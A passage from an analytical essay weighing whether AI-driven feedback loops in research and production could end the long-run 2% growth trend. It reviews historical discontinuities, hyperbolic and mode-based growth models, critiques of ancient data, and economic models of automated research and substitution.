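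Even without a mathematical singularity, AI progress could become fast enough to disrupt the 2% trend. If AI made AI research ten times faster and nothing else changed, each year would bring a decade of progress. Chan and colleagues calculate that, if AI did all the research and nothing else held it back, the pace of AI progress could rise tenfold in about a year and a half. However, all these equations describe the capability of machines, not people's incomes.

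### How often technologies leave their trends

If past technologies often leapt ahead of their trends, a leap in AI would be less surprising. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, searched for such leaps in 38 trends, including building heights and the speed of transatlantic messages.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a discontinuity by how many years progress jumped ahead of the earlier trend. At each data point, the researchers extended that trend, usually as a straight line or an exponential, and calculated how many years it would have taken to make the same progress. Suppose a quantity has been rising by two units a year and stands at 600, and five years later a new invention takes it to 800. At the old rate, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity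 is 95 years. The researchers called a discontinuity large if it was 100 years or more, and robust if they judged that it clearly departed from an established trend.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found 88 discontinuities in which progress jumped at least ten years ahead of the past trend. Of these, 39 were large, but only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced those 14, including the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and a high-temperature superconductor. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per unit of weight.

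Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large and robust discontinuity. This is at best an upper limit for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends they expected to contain jumps. A separate survey on LessWrong, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author supposes that about a third of these would pass a stricter test like AI Impacts's, which would lower the share to 8%.

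The jumps were concentrated in narrow measures. Features of particular products, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun, had 4.6 discontinuities per trend on average, and all other measures had 0.7. The broader effects were often small or hard to find:

- Nuclear weapons were not clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion than ordinary explosives.
- The first Atlantic cable needed 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for a message of more than about 1,400 words.
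- Penicillin produced no discontinuity of even ten years in American deaths from syphilis.
- American cotton production was growing just as fast before Eli Whitney's famous cotton gin as after it.

AI Impacts gives a theoretical reason to expect this. Suppose a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets passed a certain speed. Manufacturers would pay almost any price to reach it, and the first such guns would be very expensive, so bullet speed would jump without a jump in value for money. The argument depends on manufacturers seeing the threshold coming, and the researchers say they don't know how well history supports it. They also didn't study any measure as broad as national income.

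Ship size also shows that whether a change looks sudden depends on the curve one expects. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend based on the size of British warships. But the warships had been growing along a curve closer to a hyperbola, which would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the discontinuities in warship size all disappear, and the *Great Eastern* is only 11 or 13 years early. The ship lost money for years, and by Grace's account some forty years passed before anyone built a larger one. The hyperbola had fitted the data well until ships met some practical limit.

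A jump may also be the start of faster growth. Grace counted 15 trends in which the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. A lasting change in the rate can matter more than the jump itself. After the invention of the printing press, the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43, although the jump was not much bigger than others in nearby centuries.

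### How separate jumps add up to a smooth total

Total output can grow steadily even when particular technologies improve in sudden jumps. Imagine an economy with 1,000 products of equal value. The output of each one stays constant for 35 years and then doubles overnight, but the dates are evenly spread, so about 29 products jump every year. At fixed prices, total output doubles in 35 years, growing by between 1.4% and 2.9% every year, and no single jump adds more than 0.1% to the total.

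Slow adoption smooths the total further, because even an invention that doubles its users' productivity has few users at first. People kept using other methods of ginning cotton for at least sixty years after Whitney invented his machine.

Something similar may happen inside AI systems. According to *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026), Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a neural network learns separate skills one after another, starting with the most frequently needed. Each skill appears abruptly, but average performance improves smoothly because the network learns so many.

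Recent evidence about AI at work fits a smooth overall curve. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge the work of 41 language models on more than 6,000 kinds of task involving text. The success rate was only about 7 percentage points lower for tasks ten times as long, and newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks. They conclude that AI is progressing as a "rising tide" rather than in "crashing waves", where models would do nearly all tasks up to a certain length and fail at nearly all longer ones, and each new model would suddenly bring another group of tasks within reach.

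Mertens and colleagues' averages could still hide jumps on single tasks, and they tested tasks that language models had some prospect of doing. The improvement was also quick, even though it was gradual. On tasks that take people an hour and a half, success rose from about 60% to over 70% between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, they expect success rates of 88–97% by 2030, at a quality just good enough to use.

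Smooth progress can also cause a jump when it crosses a threshold. Aeroplanes improved gradually from 1903, but none could fly across the Atlantic without stopping until 1919. The first to do so was about four times as fast as the fastest liner, so the record speed for crossing the ocean jumped. Gradual gains in reliability have the same effect on long tasks. If a job has ten steps and an AI system gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the job 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the job 90% of the time, and an employer who could not use it before may now be able to.

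Whether the economy as a whole would change suddenly depends on whether many thresholds would be crossed at about the same time. In the imaginary economy, growth is smooth because the jumps are small and come at different times. If one advance in AI doubled the output of half the products in the same year, the total would rise by 50%. American income has grown steadily since 1870, which suggests that inventions have arrived at different times and spread slowly. That record is a guide to the future only to the extent that advances in AI also arrive at different times and spread slowly.

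## What the long record of growth supports

The record since 1870 is also the basis of the main argument that nobody can reasonably hold both expectations:

1. People expect living standards to grow by about 2% a year because they have done so for 150 years.
2. A singularity would break that trend.
3. So the evidence for steady growth is evidence against a singularity.

The second step is true by definition if a singularity must change the economy abruptly. The conclusion follows only for years that both forecasts cover, and even for those years, the strength of the argument depends on how well 150 years of steady growth predicts the next few decades.

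If we know only a trend's age and assume that the present is a random moment in its life, a trend that has lasted T years has a probability of T / (T + t) of lasting at least t more years. For a 150-year trend, that is 86% for another 25 years and 67% for another 75. The rule is rough and leaves out what people know about AI and growth, but it suggests that the record alone leaves about a one in three chance of a break by 2100, which could be a slowdown.

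The trend also had a beginning. If American income per person had also grown by 1.9% a year before 1870, it would have been about $190 a year in 1700, in today's money, which is too little to live on. Growth must have been much slower at some time before 1870.

Economists don't agree that the modern trend is exponential. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find strong evidence that total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital don't explain, rises by a constant amount rather than a constant percentage. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2% in the first year but by only 1% a year once it has reached 200. Income per person can grow more steadily than productivity because it also depends on capital and education, but their result is still a reason not to treat 2% growth as a law.

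### The record of millennia

World output has not grown at a steady rate over the long run. Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling has taken since the year 0, based on estimates by the economist Brad DeLong.

| Doubling complete by | Years it took |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 |
| 1570 | 600 |
| 1765 | 200 |
| 1860 | 100 |
| 1900 | 40 |
| 1940 | 40 |
| 1960 | 20 |
| 1975 | 15 |
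| 1995 | 20 |

Tom Davidson, in a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, draws two rival stories from the two records. In the standard story, income per person keeps growing at 2% a year until 2100. The explosive story extends the acceleration in world output, whose growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. If that pattern continued, growth would reach 30% a year within a few decades. Davidson gives the standard story more weight for the near future, because its data are more recent and better, and the explosive story increasing weight over longer periods.

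The standard story is about income per person in the richest countries, while the explosive one is about total world output. Through most of history, extra output fed more people and left each of them about as poor as before. The ancient part of the record therefore shows population growth accelerating far more than growth in living standards. Davidson notes that growth in income per person also sped up in several rich countries over the past 300 years, but that record is much shorter.

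People who forecast from the short record alone naturally expect growth to continue at similar rates. In the survey of long-run growth that Davidson found most useful, every expert was 90% confident that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year to 2100. The organisers had shown them growth rates only for 1900–2000 and had not asked about explosive growth. The experts may have been confident because they had considered the longer record and rejected it, but the data they were given may also have influenced them.

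### Kremer's loop between people and ideas

We need to explain why growth accelerated for millennia before we can tell whether the acceleration will resume. The economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) offers a simple explanation, which assumes that more people produce more ideas and that better technology feeds more people.

In the simplest version, output is

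Y = A × p^α

where A is the level of technology, p is population and α is a number below one. Because the amount of land is fixed, income per person falls as population rises. Following Malthus, Kremer assumes that population grows whenever income per person is above some fixed level and shrinks whenever it is below. Population therefore settles at whatever size brings income back to that level, and this size is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). If α is two-thirds, technology that is 1% better ends up supporting about 3% more people, none of them richer.

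Next come the ideas. An invention costs the same to make whether ten people use it or ten million, and Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of making one. Technology then grows at the rate g × p, where g is research productivity per person. Putting the two halves together gives

growth rate of population = g × p / (1 − α)

Twice as many people have twice as many ideas, so population grows twice as fast. Its growth rate is therefore proportional to its size, as in the hyperbolic example in which income reached infinity after 50 years.

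Kremer tested this on estimates of world population going back a million years. Population grew about half a percentage point faster for each additional billion people, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the theory requires. He also compared regions that had no contact with each other and so could not copy one another's inventions. Regions with more land, and therefore more people at the start, had faster technological change. This comparison is valuable because it doesn't depend on the shape of one curve, although there are few such regions.

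Kremer calculated that if technology had accelerated by itself, with population following, each doubling in its level would have had to make technology grow eight times faster to match the population data. Technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, but its growth did not speed up by anything like that much. Growth in income per person had risen from 0.5% to 2% a year during the nineteenth century, but it did not rise that much again in the twentieth.

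### Why the acceleration stopped around 1960

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola to 2,000 years of world population. According to their formula, population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Kremer, who built on this forecast, presumes that they were joking about the date, but his own estimates give nearly the same answer. He estimates that the population growth rate rises by half a percentage point for each additional billion people. Starting from the 3 billion alive in 1960, population would then become infinite in about 2023.

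World population stopped following the hyperbola almost as soon as the forecast appeared. It grew by 2.0% a year in the 1960s, the fastest rate in Kremer's data, and by 1.8% in the 1980s. Growth slowed because of the demographic transition, in which richer and better-educated people choose to have fewer children. Women worldwide had an average of about five children in the early 1950s and about two and a half by the late 2010s.

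Kremer's fuller model includes this change. Population can grow only so fast, because raising children takes time. Once technology improves faster than population can grow, income per person starts to rise. If people have fewer children when they are rich, population growth eventually falls, and under plausible assumptions the economy then settles into steady growth. The same theory therefore accounts for both the acceleration over millennia and the steady growth since. Both patterns depend on what people do, so neither is guaranteed to continue.

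Davidson dates the change in the richest countries to about 1880. Until then, more ideas led to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. After that, families no longer had more children as output rose, and growth in income per person soon stopped accelerating, as the theory predicts.

AI could restore this feedback loop. If AI systems could do people's work in research and production, a richer economy could pay for more of them, and they would produce more ideas. Davidson's default expectation is that growth would then accelerate, as it did before 1880.

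This undermines the first step of the argument from the trend. If growth has been steady because families stopped having more children as their incomes rose, the steadiness is good evidence only about economies in which people, rather than machines, do the research. The sceptic can still reply that AI may never be a good enough substitute for human researchers, or that ideas may become too hard to find, but the argument then depends on facts about AI and research, because the record of 2% growth is not enough to support it.

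Without AI, the same explanation gives little reason to expect 2% growth for ever. The number of researchers grew rapidly through the twentieth century, while economic growth only held steady. Since the United Nations expects population growth to slow, Davidson considers stagnation highly plausible too.

### Roodman's model and the year 2047

David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's, asked what a forecaster would predict from the whole record while knowing nothing about fertility or AI. Psychologists call this an outside view, because it relies on how often something has happened rather than on the details of the case. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), he fits a model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC.

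In rough form, the model is

growth rate = s × y^B + δ + random shocks

where y is world output, s is a constant and δ allows for steady losses or gains from outside. The important number is B, which corresponds to r − 1 in Ord's equation, so any value above zero gives a hyperbola. Kremer's simple model has B = 1. Roodman estimates 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output makes growth about 46% faster, leaving δ and the shocks aside.

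Earlier researchers fit a smooth curve to the record and treated deviations from it as error. Roodman objects that a shock changes what comes after it. A plague that shrinks the economy also slows later growth, and an early invention speeds up later growth. His model therefore includes continuous shocks that affect subsequent growth. He calculates how likely each observed level of output was given the previous one, then chooses the parameters that make the whole record most likely. Most observations then fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions.

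In the model, output starting from its 2019 level reaches infinity in a median year of 2047, and the chance that it never does is about 1 in 10^69. Infinite output is physically impossible, so Roodman reads the result as a sign that output may still increase greatly, perhaps through AI, or that the economy may collapse if growth destroys something it needs. A companion model with several inputs shows how unstable such a system can be. In two simulations whose starting amounts of technology, capital and skills differ by about 0.3%, one economy eventually explodes and the other sinks into permanent poverty.

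The year 2047 deserves less weight than the careful statistics might suggest. In the version of the model without shocks, the time left until output becomes infinite is 1 / (B × current growth rate). In 2019 that would have been 28 years only if the world economy had been growing by about 6.5% a year. It doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7% a year, and at that rate the formula gives 2068. The slowdown since the 1960s has already taken the economy off the model's path. In a model with only one variable, that slowdown can only be bad luck, so Kremer's explanation is better because it gives a cause.

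Roodman's stronger point is theoretical. A growth model that lets output determine every input, including population and technology, almost never produces constant positive growth. Economists get steady growth by assuming that some input grows steadily for reasons outside the model. Roodman is therefore puzzled that growth has been so steady for two centuries, and he finds it hard to rule out that this steadiness is a temporary departure from the longer pattern.

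### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson reads the same history as a series of steady trends, each much faster than the last. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) describes world output as a combination of exponential "modes" and includes the earlier growth of animal brains for comparison.

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Times faster than the mode before |
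|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 150 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | 250 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 140 |

A new mode starts as a tiny part of the economy, grows at its own fast rate, and goes unnoticed until it is large enough to affect the total. Hanson combines the old part *x* and the new part *y* with the formula (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*), where a high *a* makes the switch abrupt. He estimates *a* at 2.4 for the change to farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and at 0.09 for the much more gradual change to industry.

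Hanson predicts the next growth mode by assuming that the coming change will resemble one of the earlier ones. If the next mode is 140 to 250 times as fast as the industrial one, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. He calls this estimate "remarkably precise", but it depends heavily on the formula he fits to the data. When he used a sum of four exponentials, which fits almost as well, the next doubling time ranged from 0.05 to 4 years.

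His published forecasts changed accordingly. In a June 1998 message headed *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he forecast a doubling time of between one month and four years. The abstract of a later version of the paper "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days, and in the blog post *Testing My Growth Model* he settled on a month or less.

The timing is even less certain. World output grew about 480-fold under hunting and 190-fold under farming before a faster mode took over. If industry had followed the same pattern, its successor would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting give dates between 2067 and 2120. When Hanson tested his method using only data up to 1900, his preferred formula predicted that output would grow 22-fold over the twentieth century, and the simpler sum predicted 35-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold.

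Recent growth has been slower than his preferred formula implies. If industry became the larger part of the economy in 2020, growth that year should have been about 5.7%, midway between the farming and industrial rates, and rising toward more than 11%. The world economy has been growing at about half that 5.7%. His prediction of a further growth mode also relies on three earlier changes, one of which was in the brains of animals.

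Even so, Hanson's account best shows how both expectations could be right. He works through an example in which the new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises the growth rate from 4% to 4.24%. The effect in 2040 is less than a tenth as large. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did in the previous two million years. In such a world, the earlier trend would be a good guide to growth until about 2041 but would fail within a few years after that.

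### A gradual route to fast growth

Hanson had proposed a quite different route earlier in 1998. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, starts from the supply of savings. People prefer to have things now, by about 3% a year, and people who expect to be richer later want a further return for waiting. This keeps growth slow as long as good investments are limited. Let σ be the fraction of capital that people devote to making more capital, divided by the fraction of the return that investors keep for themselves. For typical attitudes to risk, Hanson's equations give

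total growth = σ × (3% − population growth) / (1 − σ)

Hanson estimated that in 1995 σ was 68% and population was growing by 1.4% a year, which gives total growth of 3.4%. If σ rises to 90%, growth is 14%, and at 95% it is 30%. He puts σ at 13% in 1750, 34% in 1825 and 50% in 1905. If it kept rising like this, it would approach 100% around 2150, and growth would become extremely fast without any single technology causing it.

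The weakness is that Hanson worked out σ from growth rates rather than measuring how much people saved. If income per person still grows by 2% a year but population growth falls to 1%, the same equations give a σ of 60%. By this measure, the world has been moving away from fast growth since 1995.

Hanson's essay argues that a technology can produce explosive growth quickly only if it greatly raises the return on the worst project that anyone still thinks worth funding, which means improving almost every kind of capital. Greatly improving a moderate number of projects may leave the growth rate unchanged, because investors race to start a good project as soon as it promises the going rate of return, and the race uses up any extra profit. Hanson thought no technology had yet met this condition. The condition helps explain why electricity and computers could transform daily life without changing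 the growth trend. It also means that steady growth through their arrival is weak evidence about a technology that could do nearly every kind of work.

### How far to trust the ancient data

The case for a long acceleration depends on figures for times when nobody counted people or output. Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), examined the sources of these figures and found very little support for a single hyperbolic law. Growth certainly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he found almost nothing to suggest that this continued an older trend. He calls most premodern estimates extremely unreliable, and traces Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single source.

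The estimates of ancient output are not independent evidence. DeLong (1998) derived them largely from population estimates, some of them Kremer's, by inferring income from how fast population was growing. Hanson and Christiano both use DeLong's work, so they agree with Kremer about the distant past partly because they rely on the same guesses.

Kremer's own table supports Garfinkel. World population grew from 7 million to 14 million between 4000 and 3000 BC, or 0.07% a year. Between AD 1 and 1000 it grew from 170 million to 265 million, or 0.04% a year. Population was about 24 times as large at the start of the later period, so its growth rate should have been about 24 times as high, but it was lower. Kremer's close fit must come mostly from recent centuries, when population and its growth rate both rose far above earlier levels.

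Kremer answers part of this objection by pointing out that random errors in the estimates would tend to hide his pattern, not create it. If a historian puts population too low at some date, growth after that date will look too fast, and small populations will seem to go with rapid growth. He adds that the historians who compiled the figures had a different theory in mind. This is a good reply to the suspicion that noise produced the result, but the data are still too poor to show whether growth was accelerating in 2000 BC.

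Some of the graphs also exaggerate the pattern. Authors often plot growth against the number of years before some future date, on a ratio scale. If that date is 2020, the six decades after 1960 take up over 40% of a graph that starts in 10,000 BC, and the recent slowdown is obvious. If the date is 2100, those decades take up about a tenth, and nearly all the points seem to fall on a straight line. This problem is limited to how the data are plotted. Kremer compares growth with the level of population, which requires no such date, and Hanson drew a second graph that avoids one.

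The predicted date of infinity also changes with the data used. In AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, data from the first five centuries AD give a date between 1700 and 2000, data from 500 to 1000 give about 2100, and data from 1300 to 1950 give the later twentieth century. Hanson's best-fitting hyperbola reached infinity in 2004. Several of these dates have passed without a singularity, so hyperbolic extrapolation is poor evidence for one in 2047.

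Garfinkel's alternative is that growth rose in a one-off transition, as people learned to use fossil fuels, organise research and build modern institutions. On this reading, the long record gives no reason to expect a singularity in any particular century. The 2% trend regains some of its weight as evidence, but not all, because the transition still ended a long period of slow growth. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to found Open Philanthropy, points out in *A note on historical economic growth* that this reading raises the question of whether another transition to a faster mode of growth is possible.

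The evidence seems to favour Garfinkel on the ancient data and Kremer on why growth stopped accelerating. Together, their arguments suggest that history is not grounds for predicting a singularity. But it contains at least one enormous rise in the growth rate, and the best explanation for the steady growth since then depends on ideas coming from people. The trend is therefore a safe basis for expecting 2% growth over the next ten years, but expecting it over the next 75 also requires a view about AI.

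### Why 2% growth cannot last for ever

Karnofsky also argued, in a 2021 essay called "This Can't Go On", that the trend cannot continue indefinitely. If the world economy grows by 2% a year for another 8,200 years, it will be 1.02^8,200 times its present size, or about 3 × 10^70 times. Karnofsky puts the number of atoms in our galaxy at less than 10^70, and people could not settle other large galaxies in that time even if they travelled at the speed of light. Every atom within reach would therefore have to support several economies as large as today's.

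Counting atoms doesn't set a strict limit on growth, because output measures value, and a better song or medicine can be worth more without using more atoms. But for steady growth to continue after people had run out of new atoms, the value they get from each atom would have to double every 35 years without end. That is hard to believe, although nobody can say, even to within a thousand years, when it would fail.

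So steady growth almost certainly can't continue forever, and "growth always continues at 2%" is a bad reason to reject the singularity. But the trend could end in a gradual slowdown instead of an explosion, and 8,200 years leaves plenty of time for growth to slow. Between 2026 and 2100, growth of 2% a year would multiply output only about fourfold.

The same limit would stop explosive growth much sooner. At 30% a year, the economy would reach 3 × 10^70 times its present size in about 620 years, and in Hanson's fastest mode it would do so in less than a decade. Explosive growth could therefore be only brief, though a few years of it would end the 2% trend.

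## Growth models in which a feedback loop ends steady growth

In Kremer's theory, growth stopped accelerating because people, who supply the ideas, no longer had more children as they got richer. Economists have since worked out what would happen if machines supplied the ideas or did the other work. In their models, steady growth is one of several possible outcomes, and which one occurs depends on a few numbers that researchers are now trying to measure.

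### Why growth is steady while people do the research

Most of these models start from an equation that Jones published in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. It can take this form:

dA/dt = c × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is its yearly improvement, L is the number of researchers, and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much faster progress gets when there are more researchers. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress. If it is lower, progress less than doubles because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers improves technology by the same percentage every year. If β is above 0, that percentage falls as technology advances, because researchers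 have already made the easier discoveries.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, which is c × L^λ / A^β. It stays constant only if the top and bottom of this fraction grow equally fast, which means that

growth rate of technology = (λ/β) × growth rate of the number of researchers

Cunningham and colleagues call the ratio λ/β the return to research. Suppose λ is 1 and β is 3. If the number of researchers rises by 6% a year, technology improves by 2% a year, and in the simplest version of the model income per person grows at the same rate. If the number of researchers stops rising, growth falls from 2% to 0.5% within 50 years.

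These values are close to estimates for the United States. In a 2020 paper quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculate that the country must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant, and they put the return to research at about 0.32. Doubling every 13 years means growing a little over 5% a year, and 0.32 times that is about 1.7%.

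Davidson, in his report for Open Philanthropy, gives about a 75% probability that a model of this kind explains the recent period of steady growth. But the model produces steady growth only if the number of researchers also grows at a constant rate, which would be a coincidence. Growth theorists have tried for decades to avoid relying on such coincidences, and Jakub Growiec proved in 2007 that a wide class of models must rely on them. Davidson discusses one exception, a 2020 model by the economist Peretto, in which research has increasing returns but new firms keep forming and spread the research effort thinly enough to hold growth constant. If a government banned new firms in that model, output would reach infinity in finite time, which Davidson finds implausible. He was not convinced by any of the models that predict exponential growth for the rest of this century.

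### When machines do the research

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, take the simplest case, in which research labour is proportional to the quality of the software. Software that is twice as good then does twice as much research on the same computers. Putting A in place of L gives

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

This is the equation Ord analysed, with 1 + λ − β as the exponent.

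| Return to research (λ/β) | Growth of technology when AI does the research |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Slows down, though technology keeps improving |
| Exactly 1 | Steady and exponential |
| Above 1 | Accelerates and reaches infinity at a finite date |

While people did the research, the return on research effort only scaled the growth rate. Once AI does the research, the return determines the kind of growth. If it is above one, doubling research effort more than doubles software quality, which provides more than the extra research effort needed for the next doubling. If it is below one, each round provides less than the next one needs.

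With Bloom's return of 0.32, automated research would gradually slow down if better technology were the only source of extra researchers. The return may be higher for software. Chan and colleagues' central estimates of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β give a return of about 1.39. Li and colleagues calculate that if software quality initially grows at a rate that would double it in 4.5 months, the equation reaches infinity in about 17 months. They offer this as an illustration, not a forecast, and Chan and colleagues regard the infinity as the point where the model breaks down. The estimate for λ is also unusually high, since economists normally expect some duplication of research, which implies a value of at most one.

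Li and colleagues confirm Ord's point that a minimum generation time removes the finite date, and find that technology then follows a double exponential.

They also ask how soon anyone could tell an accelerating loop from steady exponential growth. Suppose improvements of 5% each arrive at random intervals, and an observer records each one and knows how fast they were arriving at the start. With Chan and colleagues' estimates, Li and colleagues' formula implies that the observer would need about 45 improvements to tell the difference with a 5% chance of error either way. By then the software would be about nine times as good, and more than half of the 17 months would have passed. Real observers have much worse information, so expecting steady progress could seem reasonable well into an explosion.

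### When machines replace workers

Production contains a second feedback loop. Firms already use part of their output to buy machines, which raise output further. This does not sustain growth by itself because people have to operate the machines, and a second computer adds less to a clerk's work than the first. If machines could do all the work, the gains from adding more of them would no longer be limited by the number of workers.

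In the simplest case, output is A × K, where K is the stock of machines. If their owners reinvest a fraction s of output and a fraction d of the machines wears out each year, then

growth rate = s × A − d

Suppose $3 worth of machines produces $1 of output a year, owners reinvest a quarter of output, and 5% of machines wear out each year. The economy then grows by 3.3% a year. If technology doubles what each machine produces, growth rises to 11.7%, and if it quadruples, growth rises to 28%. A single improvement in technology therefore permanently raises the growth rate, whereas in a standard model it raises only the level of income.

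Trammell and Korinek review the economic literature on full automation and conclude that automating production alone would dramatically raise growth. Automating research would speed up this transformation but might not cause it. The 2% trend could therefore end without an intelligence explosion if machines no better than people could build more machines. An intelligence explosion confined to research laboratories might not change the trend.

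### Elasticity of substitution

Machines rarely replace workers completely, so economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how far one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. If computing gets 1% cheaper relative to labour and firms respond by using 2% more computing per hour of labour, the elasticity is 2.

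Suppose an economy starts with equal weight on information and other inputs, and information then becomes far more plentiful while the other inputs stay fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output after information rises 100-fold (start = 1) | Highest possible output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 30 | no limit |

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) focuses on whether information can easily replace other inputs in production. He writes that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, but that this doesn't necessarily imply anything about growth in the whole economy, which also needs labour, energy and materials. If information can easily replace these inputs, growth could rise without bound. If the elasticity of substitution between information and the other inputs is below one,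 each input is essential and output has a ceiling, so better computers eventually stop raising it. At an elasticity of 0.5, even infinite information could only double output.

### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, looked for signs that growth was about to take off. He first tested how people's spending responds to falling prices. If they spend a larger share of their income on the goods that improve fastest, the economy shifts towards those goods and total growth rises. If they spend a smaller share, slow-improving goods such as haircuts come to dominate and growth falls, which the economist William Baumol had called a "cost disease".

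Nordhaus compared changes in price and spending for 89 categories of American consumption between 1929 and 2012. Spending tended to fall in categories whose prices fell relative to others, because people did not buy enough more to offset the lower price. An earlier study of his found that industries with slow productivity growth tended to take a rising share of output, although that result was only marginally significant.

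These tests can rule out only a mild version of the singularity. Even if people did shift their spending towards the fastest-improving goods, total consumption would grow no faster than those goods. Unbounded growth requires substitution in production, with firms relying more and more on rapidly improving information capital. Nordhaus also noted that productivity growth had not accelerated in recent years. He concluded overall that the singularity "is not near", and kept that conclusion in the version he published in 2021.

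His evidence is good on the economy of that time but weaker on the future, because the data come from decades when computers mostly helped people do their jobs. The data show how well computers of that kind replaced other inputs. If machines learn to do the tasks that now limit output, the elasticity of substitution for the whole economy can change.

Nordhaus argues that full substitution would end steady growth. He discusses Herbert Simon, a pioneer of both AI and economics, who predicted in 1965 that computers would be able to do anything a person can do, but that productivity would rise without greatly accelerating. Nordhaus thinks the second prediction probably contradicts the first. His model supports him if computers can do all this work cheaply enough for firms to use them, which Simon's first prediction does not guarantee.

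### How three models reach different conclusions

In the 2017 paper that founded this literature, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones model work as many tasks that machines gradually take over. They show that growth can stay steady even when automation is nearly complete, provided the tasks are poor substitutes for each other.

A formula for research makes their result easier to follow. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives the most that L people could produce with unlimited help from machines:

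highest possible output = L × h^(−1/(1−σ))

where h is the share of tasks that only people can do and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, here below one. If σ is 0.5, halving h quadruples the limit, because people can concentrate on fewer tasks. If h shrinks by 1% of itself every year, the limit rises by about 2% a year, indefinitely. The 2% trend could therefore be what steady automation looks like, and further automation at the same pace would continue it.

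Davidson focuses on what happens if AI replaces human labour very effectively. He took models that economists had designed to explain the recent period of steady growth and changed only the assumption about how well capital can replace labour. The changed models typically predicted explosive growth. In them, capital and technology together have increasing returns, so doubling both more than doubles output, and the extra output is reinvested in both. He concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain, partly because the necessary automation may never happen.

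Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, in a 2023 review of the arguments, also start from AI that can replace human workers, but they allow for diminishing returns to machines. Suppose output is A × K^α, where A is the level of technology, K is the number of machines, and α is below one if land or something else remains scarce. If machines do the research, and technology rises with research effort at Bloom's estimated return of 0.32, then A rises in proportion to K^0.32 and output in proportion to K^(α + 0.32). Whenever α is above 0.68, output grows more than in proportion to the number of machines, which is enough to make growth accelerate. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore regard explosive growth as hard to avoid once AI can replace workers, even with weak returns to research.

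The Foundation for American Innovation essay objects that they assume too much:

- The return of 0.32 describes research by people, and it may fall towards zero as AI researchers multiply.
- Increasing returns in one firm may not extend to the economy. A pizzeria can put its profits into making pizza more efficiently, but people get sick of pizza, and ideas for making pizza may not help anyone make hamburgers.
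- Machines that build machines need someone to buy what they produce, and people have only 24 hours a day in which to consume it.

The first objection is fair, because nobody has observed the return to research at such a scale. The second is less persuasive if AI can do nearly every kind of work, because the same AI could improve hamburgers too. The third is wrong to equate output with consumption, because GDP also counts new machines. Still, it shows how GDP might explode while living standards rose much more slowly.

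The essay's forecast is unusual in that it predicts an intelligence explosion and a temporary, possibly dramatic, rise in growth, but not sustained growth of 30% a year.

### Loops that strengthen each other

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several kinds of research at once, so that progress in one field can speed up research in another. For example, better software can help design chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers. A richer economy can also pay for more research of every kind.

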